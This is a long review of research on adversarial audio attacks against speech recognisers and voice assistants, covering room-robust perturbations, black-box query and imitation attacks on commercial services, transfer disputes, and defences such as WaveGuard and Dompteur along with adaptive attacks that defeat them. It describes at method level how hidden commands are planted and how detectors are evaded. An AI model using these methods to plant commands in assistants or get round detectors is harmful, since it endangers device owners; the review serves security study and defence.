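$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\Big[\ell\big(f((x+\delta)*h),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a collection of room impulse responses and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The program repeatedly samples an impulse response, adds that room's echoes to the altered clip, and adjusts the clip to bring the transcript closer to the target. Convolution is only multiplication and addition, so the gradient is easy to compute through it. The method, called expectation over transformation, comes from work on images, where Athalye and colleagues used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier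 labeled a rifle from almost every angle.

The speech researchers averaged over different distortions. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used random noise but no echoes. It attacked Kaldi by altering songs until Kaldi's most likely speech sound for each slice of audio matched that of a spoken command. Adding noise during the search made the altered songs less sensitive to the loudspeaker and microphone.

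In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma combined noise with 615 impulse responses recorded in real rooms. They confined the perturbation to a band of frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms. For Imperio, Schönherr and colleagues simulated box-shaped rooms, each described by ten numbers: three for its size, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and one for how long echoes last. The Metamorph attack started from a small set of real measurements, and its second phase removed features of the perturbation that suited only the places measured.

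### What happened in real rooms

All these attacks except Qin's used a real loudspeaker and microphone. The researchers always passed the recording to an open-source speech recognition model.

| Attack | Recogniser | Room | Distance | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Kaldi | Meeting room, 16 × 8 m | 1.5 m | 60–96%, depending on loudspeaker and command |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | Meeting room | 0.5 m | 10 of 10 plays for each of six selected clips |
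| Imperio | Kaldi | Laboratory with adjustable echo, 8 × 7 m | About 3 m | 0 to 5 of 20 clips |
| Imperio | Kaldi | Lecture room, meeting room and office | About 2 to 4 m | 1 or 2 of 20 clips in each |
| Metamorph, set for reliability | DeepSpeech | Office | Up to 6 m | Over 90% |
| Metamorph, set for sound quality | DeepSpeech | Office | Up to 3 m | Over 90% |

The last column mixes several measures of success. Yuan and colleagues report the share of words that Kaldi got right, not the share of complete commands. Their more than 200 altered songs scored 100% when given to Kaldi as files. Played over the air on the best loudspeaker, one ten-word command scored 90%, so on average one word in ten was wrong, which can be enough to make a command fail.

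Yakura and Sakuma required the complete phrase to be recognized, but their phrases were only two or three words long, such as "open the door". For each combination of phrase and music, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that always worked. Their result shows that such clips exist, and an attacker needs only one, but it doesn't show how often the method would produce a working clip for a room where the attacker cannot test. The clips also worked when broadcast to a portable FM radio in the same room.

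The Imperio figures look poor partly because the test was stricter. Each clip had to produce a full sentence with no errors, and the researchers did not preselect the best clips by playing them in the room. In the laboratory, 5 of 20 clips succeeded when echoes were short, and at most 2 when they were longer. One clip worked in the office even with the loudspeaker outside an open door. Schönherr and colleagues also report that clips made for rooms in general clearly outperformed clips tailored to the test room. Word error rates support this, but the counts of complete successes do not, because each approach succeeded with 6 of 60 clips across speech, music and birdsong. Knowing the room gave no clear advantage, which is still bad for defenders because attackers may not need that information.

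Metamorph's results are the strongest. Its success rate fell only to an average of 85.5% in most positions where something blocked the direct path, and the attack still worked when the receiver moved at 1 metre per second. It needed a fairly quiet room, with the clip more than 25 decibels above the background. Metamorph is hard to compare with Imperio because their targets, DeepSpeech and Kaldi, work so differently, and one may be easier to fool.

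All these attacks were white-box, but some of the songs Yuan and colleagues had made for Kaldi also worked, unpredictably, on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser widely used in China whose model they did not know. "Open the door" and "good night" scored 100%, both as files and through a loudspeaker. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% as a file, probably two words out of three, and 0% through a loudspeaker. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech.

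### The price in audible noise

Qin and colleagues measured the conflict between keeping the changes inaudible and making them work when played in a room most directly, by making three versions of their attack and testing each on listeners. The room tests were simulations of 100 rooms that had not been used in the search for those changes.

| Version | Target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Listeners who picked out the original |
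|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 0% | 23% | 66% |
| Made for many rooms | 63% | 100% | 97% |
| Made for many rooms, then masked | 50% | 83% | 89% |

Masking a robust clip helped a little, but most people still heard noise. The true gap between the first row and the other two is probably larger, because listeners in the later tests reported noise in only 6% of unaltered clips, compared with 19% in the first test. Perhaps the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner. About a fifth of the robust clips lost their robustness with any masking. Qin and colleagues state that their clips did not yet work when actually played aloud.

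CommanderSong's perturbations also had to be louder to work through loudspeakers. In the versions for direct input, the song was 14 to 18.6 decibels above the perturbation, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the song's power. In the versions for loudspeakers, the ratio was below 2 decibels, and the perturbation had around 70% of the song's power. In an online survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% noticed something abnormal in the direct-input versions, depending on the type of music, compared with 65% in the loudspeaker versions. In the Imperio experiments, adding hearing thresholds made the perturbations quieter, but with short simulated echoes the number of fully successful clips fell from 5 of 20 to none. Schönherr and colleagues ran no listening test on these clips. Setting Metamorph for sound quality instead of reliability reduced distortion from 25.2 to 21.1 on Chen and colleagues' own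 measure, but halved the attack's range.

A better model of the room can reduce the perturbation an attack needs. When Yakura and Sakuma repeated their attack without the recorded echoes, relying on noise and the frequency limit alone, they needed a perturbation with 2.6 times the power of the music to plant "hello world" in a Bach cello suite. With the echoes included, the music had 8.5 times the power of the perturbation. The host clip also affects how much change is needed. A pop song with singing needed less than the cello for every phrase they tried, presumably because a voice already supplies some of the speech sounds. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that when they used silence as the host clip, the result sounded much like the spoken command.

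Even listeners who noticed a perturbation generally could not make out the command. None of the 204 people in the CommanderSong survey could identify a word of the hidden commands, and those who noticed noise mostly blamed the loudspeaker or a radio. Yakura and Sakuma tested each clip on 25 listeners, of whom between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. When the researchers then offered eight phrases to choose from, most listeners said they could not tell. Of the 46 who chose one, 6 were right, about as many as guessing would produce. These perturbations seem to reveal less than the noise-like commands of 2016, which listeners could often identify when given options.

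The Metamorph study reports that its 50 volunteers did not notice any changed word in up to 99.5% of cases. People can hear noise without hearing a changed word, so this result does not justify the word "inaudible" in the paper's title. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2023, when *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* sampled impulse responses to try to make the same clip both imperceptible and robust to playback in a room.

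### Disguise instead of silence

Another approach is to leave the perturbation audible but make it sound like an innocent noise. Chen and colleagues shaped some of Metamorph's noise to resemble background music, which they called "acoustic graffiti". In 2026, attackers of voice agents shaped perturbations to resemble natural echo.

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, took this approach furthest in 2020, because they wanted to attack live speech. The other attacks played a finished clip that contained both the host sound and the perturbation. When a person is speaking, the attacker can only add a sound from a nearby loudspeaker, without knowing what the person will say or when. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a universal perturbation, about half a second long, that satisfies

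$$f\big(x(t) + \delta(t-\tau)\big) = y$$

for any speech $x$ and any delay $\tau$ that places the pulse somewhere within it. The search averages over many speech samples and delays, as well as over echoes and background noise. It also pulls the pulse towards an everyday sound such as birdsong, a car horn or ventilation.

AdvPulse succeeded in over 89.6% of attempts on average indoors and in 76.0% inside vehicles, despite engine and road noise. But its targets were simpler than Kaldi or DeepSpeech. One was a Google model that recognises short spoken commands from a fixed list, and the other identified who was speaking. Making the command model mistake "yes" for "no" is much like fooling an image classifier. Making a system transcribe live speech as a whole sentence chosen by the attacker would be much harder, and the AdvPulse experiments did not include it.

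## 2017–2022: Attacks on commercial assistants, and incidents outside the laboratory

Most of the perturbations described so far came from white-box attacks on open-source recognisers. An attacker cannot repeat these attacks directly on Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, whose models are secret. Ultrasound avoids this problem. For attacks using audio files or ordinary loudspeakers, researchers tried distorting speech in ways that almost every recogniser ignores, training an imitation of the secret model, and querying the secret model until an attack worked.

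### Distortions that most recognisers ignore

Even when a speech recognition model is secret, the system usually computes well-known features from the audio before passing them to the model. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to make a spoken command hard for people to understand while barely changing these features. They reversed the samples within very short windows, randomised the phase of each frequency, added loud tones above the frequency range that recognisers keep, and sped the command up.

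Reversal works because MFCC features omit phase. For a slice containing the four samples 1, 2, 3, 4, the Fourier transform gives frequencies with squared strengths of 100, 8, 4 and 8. The reversed slice, 4, 3, 2, 1, has the same strengths, although it is a different sound. Randomising the phase exploits the same omission. The transform describes each frequency by a complex number $a+bi$ with strength $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so an attacker can replace $3+4i$ with $5$ without changing the strength.

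In the actual attack, the reversed windows were much shorter than a recogniser's slices and did not line up with them, so the features matched only approximately. The attacker therefore had to find out by trial and error how much distortion a given recogniser would tolerate, which took fewer than ten queries for the commercial services.

Abdullah and colleagues tested 12 systems, seven of them commercial. Ten were speech recognisers, including those of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and each accepted at least one distorted version of every phrase the researchers tried on it, such as "pay money" or "open the door". The other two, Microsoft services that identify speakers, attributed the distorted recordings to the original speakers. An attacker with a recording of a device's owner might therefore pass a voice check as well.

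The researchers also played clips through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from a microphone and submitted the recordings. Across six recognisers, 20 of 24 clips produced the complete phrase, and DeepSpeech accepted all 15 that it received. Four of the 20 were for a version of Kaldi that had rejected the researchers' first choices and accepted only less distorted clips. The experiment tested recognisers, not assistants in people's homes, and the phrases did not include wake words.

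The study's weakest evidence is on what people hear. Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test, arguing that a small one would add nothing to established research on hearing. They narrowed about 20,000 successful clips to fewer than ten, and an attacker could then listen to these and pick the worst-sounding. The garbled "call 911" command of 2016 had already shown the risk of researchers relying on their own hearing.

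### Wrong transcripts from a few altered frames

The same group also developed an untargeted attack for people who want to hide their phone calls from an automated surveillance system they cannot test (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). The paper's title, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, comes from a result in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as the name of a town in Florida.

Their method splits speech into components, either the frequencies of a Fourier transform or patterns computed from the recording itself. It removes weak components, rebuilds the sound and checks the transcript, adjusting the removal threshold as needed. Recognisers evidently rely on these weak components, which people barely need to understand speech.

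Altering only a few frames (short slices of audio) caused wrong transcripts in up to 100% of cases, with fewer than 15 queries per clip. Vowels were especially vulnerable. The altered clips also worked on recognisers the attacker had not queried and after transmission over a mobile network. A test with listeners recruited online found no statistically significant difference in how they perceived the altered and original recordings. However, the attack cannot make an assistant carry out a chosen command.

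### Training an imitation

To hide chosen commands in music, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil’s Whisper*, trained a local model to imitate each commercial service. They generated spoken commands with a speech synthesiser, varied the recordings, sent them to the service and used its answers as training data. They could then use the local model's gradients to make clips that might also work on the commercial service.

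Imitation alone worked poorly. After about 5,100 queries, only 25% of the clips made with the local model worked against Google's service. Earlier attacks on commercial image classifiers had exceeded 90% with 800 queries, though on a much simpler task. Chen and colleagues therefore combined a smaller imitation, trained with about 1,500 queries, with the large Kaldi model that CommanderSong had attacked. The Kaldi model captured general features of speech, while the imitation captured some of the target's behaviour. The researchers used both to generate clips and selected the most promising.

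The combination produced working clips for nearly all the target commands on most of the four services tested, from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. For 98% of the commands, at least one clip also worked over the air on the corresponding assistant. But an over-the-air clip counted as successful if the device carried out its command at least twice in up to 30 plays. That rate may be enough only for an attacker who can play the song many times.

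In an online study, no listener identified a command after hearing a clip once. The demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* recommends playing the clips to people who do not know about the research, to avoid priming.

The method also used the confidence scores that some services return with a transcript. *ALIF* (2024), a later paper on such attacks, points out that most commercial services return only the text. When a rival group reproduced Devil's Whisper on five services, omitting the score-based steps where no scores were available, the attack had a success rate of about 50%.

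### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also search for a working clip directly, without an imitation. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava used a genetic algorithm, which makes many slightly altered copies of a recording, keeps those that bring the model closest to the target word, combines and alters them, and repeats. They reported 87% success against a small model that chose one word from a short list. Taori and colleagues extended the idea to whole phrases on DeepSpeech, but their attack needed about 300,000 queries and access to the model's internal probabilities, and succeeded only 35% of the time.

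*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes Occam, an attack that needs only the final transcript. This is a severe restriction, because the transcript does not show how close a failed candidate came to producing the target text. A search of this kind can start with a sound that already produces that text and make it more like the host clip, keeping only changes that leave the transcript the same. A recording may contain nearly 100,000 samples, too many to adjust well at once, so Occam divides them into groups and searches each group in turn, learning which samples are best changed together.

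Occam succeeded in every attempt against services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. The host clips had on average about 27 times the power of the perturbations. The attack took about 30,000 queries, which would take more than eight hours at one query a second. Services may also charge for each query or detect the unusual traffic.

Assistants such as Siri offer no public service to query, so Zheng and colleagues built another attack, NI-Occam, that sends no queries. It uses a local model's gradients to embed in the host clip the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition. When played over the air to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an iFLYTEK system, the clips succeeded 52% of the time on average. After one listen, volunteers recognised the command in 6.4% of the clips. The perturbations were louder than Occam's, with about a ninth of the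 host clip's power.

| Attack | Target | Queries | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted speech, 2019 | Commercial recognisers, as files | Under 10 | Every phrase tried |
| Altered frames, 2019 | Several recognisers, any wrong transcript | Under 15 | Up to 100% |
| Devil's Whisper | Four commercial services, as files | About 1,500 per service | Nearly all commands on most services |
| Devil's Whisper | Assistants, over the air | No further training queries | 98% of commands, at least 2 of up to 30 plays |
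| Occam | Five commercial services, as files | About 30,000 | 100% |
| NI-Occam | Five assistants, over the air | None | 52% |

Devil's Whisper uses its queries to train a model that the attacker can reuse for many commands, whereas Occam has to search again for each new clip, so their query counts are not directly comparable.

Companies disagreed about how serious such attacks were. According to the demonstration page for *EvilHarmony*, another attack on commercial recognisers, Google rated its impact as high and paid the researchers $5,000, while Microsoft rated its severity as low.

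### The dispute over transfer

Devil's Whisper and NI-Occam both depend on transfer, which the 2020 review by Abdullah and colleagues found to be almost absent. The reviewers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random starting values. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 adversarial examples for 11 target phrases. When the examples were tested on other copies, the target phrase never appeared among the ten most likely transcripts.

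They then trained another nine copies with identical starting points, and again nothing transferred. A different gradient method, chosen because it produces examples that the attacked model accepts with high confidence, also failed in all 239,968 cases. (That total omits the 64,293 examples listed for "open the door".)

Some examples did transfer when the reviewers made the task as easy as possible by targeting the model's second most likely transcript instead of a command. Quiet perturbations then transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%.

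Abdullah and colleagues blame tiny random differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations during training. These differences build up, so the boundaries between transcripts fall in slightly different places in two copies of a model. A quiet perturbation typically pushes a recording just across a boundary in one model, so the recording may not cross the boundary in another. A louder perturbation can push it further. This explains why copying the training recipe exactly does not help the attacker, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because developers train image classifiers on the same kind of hardware and attacks often transfer even between very different image models. Attacks on speech recognition also have to get a whole sentence right instead of one label, which probably matters too.

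A rival review, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), argued that the examples had failed because they fitted one model too closely. Its experiments used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech, but added the noise and room echoes that Yakura and Sakuma had used to make their clips work over the air. Clips for five of the ten target phrases then transferred to Microsoft's commercial recogniser. Of the 439 clips for these phrases that worked on DeepSpeech, 325 (74%) also worked on Microsoft's recogniser.

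That figure overstates the attack's reliability. A clip counted as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the service's five top-ranked transcriptions. The researchers also made all the clips for each phrase from one two-second piece of a song, saving a version at every tenth step of the search, so the 439 clips are variations on about five sounds. The perturbations were also loud, with 6% to 41% of the song's power.

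Oddly, 87 of 92 clips for "turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's service, but none worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech, so similarity between models cannot be the main factor in transfer. Perhaps the added noise and echoes led the search to produce sounds closer to a real spoken command, which many recognisers would accept. The rival review found that timing might matter too. DeepSpeech could recognise "weather" in a sound lasting only about 120 milliseconds, far shorter than anyone could say it, and another recogniser is unlikely to accept such a sound.

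CommanderSong's partial success on iFLYTEK may have another explanation. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK had adapted the same Kaldi model that the songs were made to fool, in which case the attacker would have unknowingly had a model closely related to the target. But the rival review also reports using the Devil's Whisper code to make clips for two commands that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services, and a shared base model seems less likely to explain success on both.

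The two reviews mostly tested different kinds of perturbation. Quiet ones fitted to one neural recogniser did not transfer to others, while louder ones built to survive distortion sometimes did. An attacker could therefore attack some commercial services, but not with the nearly inaudible changes that worked on open-source models. Researchers returned to the question of transfer in 2026 with much larger recognisers.

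### A retest on later products

In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues repeated several of these attacks on commercial products. They sent files to recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, then played clips to five assistants. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Attack | Google, Amazon, Microsoft services | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
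| Garbled speech, 2016 method | 9, 9, 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed windows | 9, 8, 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random phase | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10, 2, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The services still accepted many of the files, so improvements in the recognisers had not made these attacks obsolete. However, the same kinds of clip almost always failed when played to a device running an assistant. To check whether the music in Devil's Whisper was drowning out the commands, Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary spoken commands into it at the same power, and the devices recognised them all. The researchers suspect that the devices' processing removes the perturbation before it reaches the recogniser. Siri and Bixby also respond poorly to any noisy speech, which protects them from attackers but makes them less useful in noisy places.

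The zeros for Devil's Whisper do not necessarily contradict the 2020 study. If each of the ten attempts was a single play, a clip that only just met the earlier standard of two successes in 30 would fail all ten about half the time. Such clips would fail every attempt on all three of Google Home, Echo and Cortana, which the original study had attacked, about one time in eight. But the original clips presumably did better than the minimum, so either the devices had improved or the attack was always sensitive to the room and equipment.

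SMACK, a newer attack, did somewhat better over the air. It changes the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding noise, and it succeeded in four of ten attempts on Google Home and three on Siri. It can only produce transcripts that sound similar to the original words, so an attacker cannot use it to hide an arbitrary command in a song.

### Commands from televisions and loudspeakers

Outside the laboratory, voice assistants responded to undisguised commands from strangers. One such incident, in January 2017, was accidental. A San Diego television station reported on a six-year-old girl who had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Amazon Echo. A presenter repeated the gist of her request on air, and viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses too.

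In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered viewers' Google Home speakers with a television advertisement in which an actor asked, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The speakers began reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger, which people then edited to make the answer less flattering. Within hours Google stopped its devices from responding to the advertisement, but blocking one known recording would not stop somebody from broadcasting a different one.

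Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella demonstrated a more dangerous version in *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022). They made Echo devices play spoken commands through their own loudspeakers, either over Bluetooth or from an internet radio station, and the devices obeyed the commands. Diao and colleagues had done much the same with a phone in 2014. An attacker using Bluetooth first had to be close enough to pair with the device, while one using internet radio had to get the device to play the attacker's station.

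Anyone in the room could have understood the commands in all three cases, so these cases are evidence that assistants accept speech from any source, but not that anyone has used hidden commands against the public. Public reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, if they happen at all, because the victim of a successful hidden command may not know there is anything to report.

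## 2016–2024: Defences for speech recognisers and the attacks that answered them

Carlini and colleagues, who made the noise-like commands of 2016, also proposed ways to stop them. The defence has to come after recording, from the software or the owner, because these commands are audible sound and the microphone records them correctly. Microphone covers and filters that block ultrasound therefore do not help.

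### Alerts, challenges and a classifier

A device can beep, vibrate or flash a light whenever it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues calculated that cancelling the beep by playing the same tone exactly out of phase is nearly impossible, even under assumptions that strongly favour the attacker. The bigger problem is that people get used to alerts and ignore them.

A device can also ask the owner to confirm a command. A fixed answer such as "yes" offers little protection, because the attacker can hide that word too. A random challenge is harder to answer, so the researchers looked at audio CAPTCHAs, recordings of digits or letters that are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. They cut up 50 recordings from each of two services and sent the pieces to Google's recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the challenges from Google's own reCaptcha and more than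 half of those from the other service. People often struggle with these recordings, so an attacker's software could pass a challenge that the owner fails. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) described challenges that use adversarial examples, the attackers' own method, to confuse software that tries to solve them.

Carlini and colleagues also tried discarding audio samples at random before recognition. Garbled commands are only just clear enough for the recogniser, so a little damage should ruin them and leave ordinary speech intact. When the filter kept 80% of the samples, the share of garbled commands that Google transcribed correctly fell from 41.7% to 7.5%, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell by about 14%. When it kept 92%, accuracy on ordinary speech fell by only about 1%, but Google still transcribed 26.6% of the garbled commands correctly. Carlini and colleagues conclude that such a filter can spare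 normal audio while "effectively eliminating hidden voice commands", but neither of these settings achieved both.

Their most successful defence was a simple classifier that used statistics of the sound to separate garbled commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8% of garbled commands and rejected 0.2% of normal ones. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every 25 days.

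The 99.8% figure applies to commands made by the same method as the training examples. On 51 commands from the researchers' white-box attack, which were new to the classifier, detection fell to 69.3%. None of these commands was designed to evade a classifier, unlike those of a 2021 attack called HVAC. Such classifiers use features of the whole clip, but a recogniser needs only the parts that carry speech. HVAC therefore mixed a garbled command with a normal recording of it, which made the clip's overall features more ordinary, and changed the speed and pitch so that people would still not understand it.

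### Comparing a clip with part of itself

A detector that does not need examples of attacks would avoid this problem. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), by Yang, Li and colleagues, proposed one for perturbations like those of Carlini and Wagner. The attacker computes the perturbation for the whole clip, and a recurrent network carries information between slices, so cutting the clip short should disturb the planted sentence more than it disturbs real speech.

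The detector transcribes the first part of a clip separately, then compares the result with the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. These are examples from their experiments, with the clip cut in half:

| Clip | Full transcript | Transcript of the first half | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1 of 6 |
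| Adversarial | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3 of 3 |
| Adversarial | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer | 3 of 3 |

A threshold anywhere between 17% and 100% would sort these three correctly. Researchers use the AUC score to judge a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Yang and colleagues' detector scored about 0.93 on two collections of speech and caught every CommanderSong clip they tried.

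They then attacked their own detector. Perturbing only the first half of the clip worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed. In a third attack, they tried to produce the intended transcript from both the whole clip and its first half. This lowered the detector's score to about 0.6 when the detector also cut at the halfway point. When it cut at a random point, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.89, depending on how many cutting points the attacker had prepared for. They concluded that random cutting made the detector robust.

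Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported a retest. One detail of the original results had looked wrong. The attack had no limit on loudness, yet it often failed. An attack like that should always succeed in the end, if only by drowning out the original speech, so its failure pointed to a fault in the attack. The retest used essentially the same idea, minimising

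$$\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \ell\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\,t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered clip, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ its first part, $t$ the target sentence and $t_{\text{pre}}$ the beginning of that sentence. It is important to use the beginning of the target here, not the beginning of whatever the recogniser currently outputs for the whole clip. Early in the search that output is still wrong, and the two terms would pull against each other. The new attack prepared for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the clip at once, which turned out to cover the points in between as well.

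Every clip produced the target sentence and fooled the detector. Evading the detector raised the median peak of the perturbation from 41 to 46, or about 1 decibel, on a scale where samples span 65,536 values.

This is why a defence should be tested against adaptive attacks. Clips made before a defence existed show only whether it stops those clips, and real attackers can study a defence once it is in use. The case also shows that an adaptive test by the defence's own designers may not be enough. Yang and colleagues did more than most by trying three adaptive attacks, but poor results for an attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak.

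*Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (Liu and Ditzler, 2020) describes another way to evade the detector. It adds a term to the search that favours clips for which the network relies more on the current slice of sound and less on stored information from other slices. If the planted words depend less on their surroundings, cutting the clip disturbs them less. For most settings, the partial and full transcripts agreed better than they did for Carlini and Wagner's clips.

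A related defence runs two or more different recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, point out that its security depends on attacks not transferring between systems. Quiet perturbations mostly did not transfer in the experiments of 2020 and 2021. But an attacker who knows all the recognisers could presumably search for a perturbation that works on every one of them, without relying on transfer.

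### Comparing a clip with a distorted copy

Faint noise or compression was also enough to make Carlini and Wagner's clips fail. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used this fragility to detect attacks. It transcribes a clip, distorts it, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. It measures the difference as the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

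In one example, a speaker says "this is no place for you" and the altered clip transcribes as "hey google". When the clip is distorted, the recogniser returns the original sentence. Turning "hey google" into that sentence takes 19 edits, and the sentence has 24 characters, so the difference is 79%. An ordinary clip of someone saying "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" gives the same transcript before and after all five distortions, a difference of 0%.

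The distortions were:

- reducing the sampling rate and then filling in the missing samples;
- rounding each sample to one of a small number of levels;
- turning down the lowest and highest frequencies;
- converting the sound to a mel spectrogram, which keeps the strength of each frequency band but not the phase, and rebuilding a waveform from it;
- linear predictive coding, which describes each short stretch of sound as a filter shaped by the speaker's vocal tract and then plays random noise through that filter.

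All five worked well against existing attacks. They classified between 95% and 100% of clips correctly for Carlini and Wagner's attack and both of Qin's, including the version built to survive room echoes. Accuracy was lower, between 83% and 92%, for a universal perturbation that only garbles the transcript, probably because a garbled sentence is closer to the original than a planted one. The defence does not affect the ordinary transcript, since it uses the distorted copy only for comparison. It requires a second transcription and up to 0.8 seconds of processing per clip on an ordinary processor.

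The adaptive attack looked for a perturbation that produces the target sentence both with and without the distortion $g$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell\big(g(x+\delta),\,t\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i|\delta_i| < \varepsilon$$

Rounding usually makes the gradient zero, because a tiny change to a sample leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker can get around this by rounding normally when computing the transcript but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. This shortcut was too crude for the mel spectrogram and linear prediction, so Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of both.

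| Distortion | Limit on the peak, $\varepsilon$ | Loudness of the perturbation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | 500 | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Resampling | 500 | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Linear prediction | 500 | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 50% |

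Filtering had been 99.5% accurate against Carlini and Wagner's clips, where guessing would be 50% accurate, but an attacker who knew about the filter could defeat it with a perturbation barely 1 decibel louder. Defeating the mel spectrogram conversion required raising the perturbation's peak from about 0.5% of the clip's peak to about 18%. An attacker has to change parts of the sound that survive the conversion, and these are mostly the parts that matter for understanding speech.

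How loud a perturbation must be to defeat each distortion depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues had also defeated rounding, but with a perturbation at about −10 decibels. They allowed only changes that were whole multiples of the rounding step, although a much smaller change can push a sample across a rounding boundary if it is already close. The later attack beat coarser rounding with a perturbation more than 25 decibels quieter. The mel spectrogram remained the most promising of the five distortions, but a better attack might likewise defeat it with a quieter perturbation. Researchers later applied WaveGuard to audio-language models.

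### Removing what people cannot hear

Cleaning the audio before recognition might make detection unnecessary. Several studies reviewed in *aaeCAPTCHA* proposed doing this with MP3 compression, but Carlini and Wagner had already made louder adversarial clips that still fooled the recogniser after compression.

Dompteur goes further by retraining the recogniser on cleaned audio. Its designers include several of the researchers who had used masking thresholds to hide perturbations in 2018, and they now used the thresholds to remove hiding places. For each slice $n$ and frequency $k$, the filter compares the sound's level $S$ with the threshold $H$ and keeps the sound only if

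$$S(n,k) > H(n,k) + \Phi$$

With $\Phi = 0$, the first filter removes sounds that people cannot hear. Higher values also remove sounds up to $\Phi$ decibels above the hearing threshold. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

Retraining matters because ordinary recognisers use inaudible sound. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed it from the input of an unmodified Kaldi, the word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. After retraining, the error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so the recogniser had largely stopped relying on inaudible sound. The 2018 attack failed completely against the retrained version.

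An adaptive attacker can include the filters in the search for a perturbation. The researchers tried to plant a four-word sentence in 50 clips, choosing both the sentence and the clips to make the attack easy. The last column compares the loudness of the original clip with that of the perturbation, averaged over short segments, so a negative number means the perturbation is louder.

| Recogniser and attack | Successful clips | Clip relative to perturbation |
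|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, hidden perturbation | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, no attempt to hide | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 0$ | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 6$ | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 12$ | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 14$ | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels of noise. That figure is the difference between the first row and the row for $\Phi = 12$, which averages only two clips. The attack failed on the other 48 clips, which is arguably the stronger result.

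The table also gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Removing only inaudible sound ($\Phi = 0$) set back an attacker who was not trying to hide by just 2.4 decibels. Most of the protection came from also removing sounds that people can hear, which makes the recogniser less accurate on normal speech. At $\Phi = 14$ the error rate on normal speech was 7.83%, about a third higher than unmodified Kaldi's. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that the attack might succeed on other clips even at that setting.

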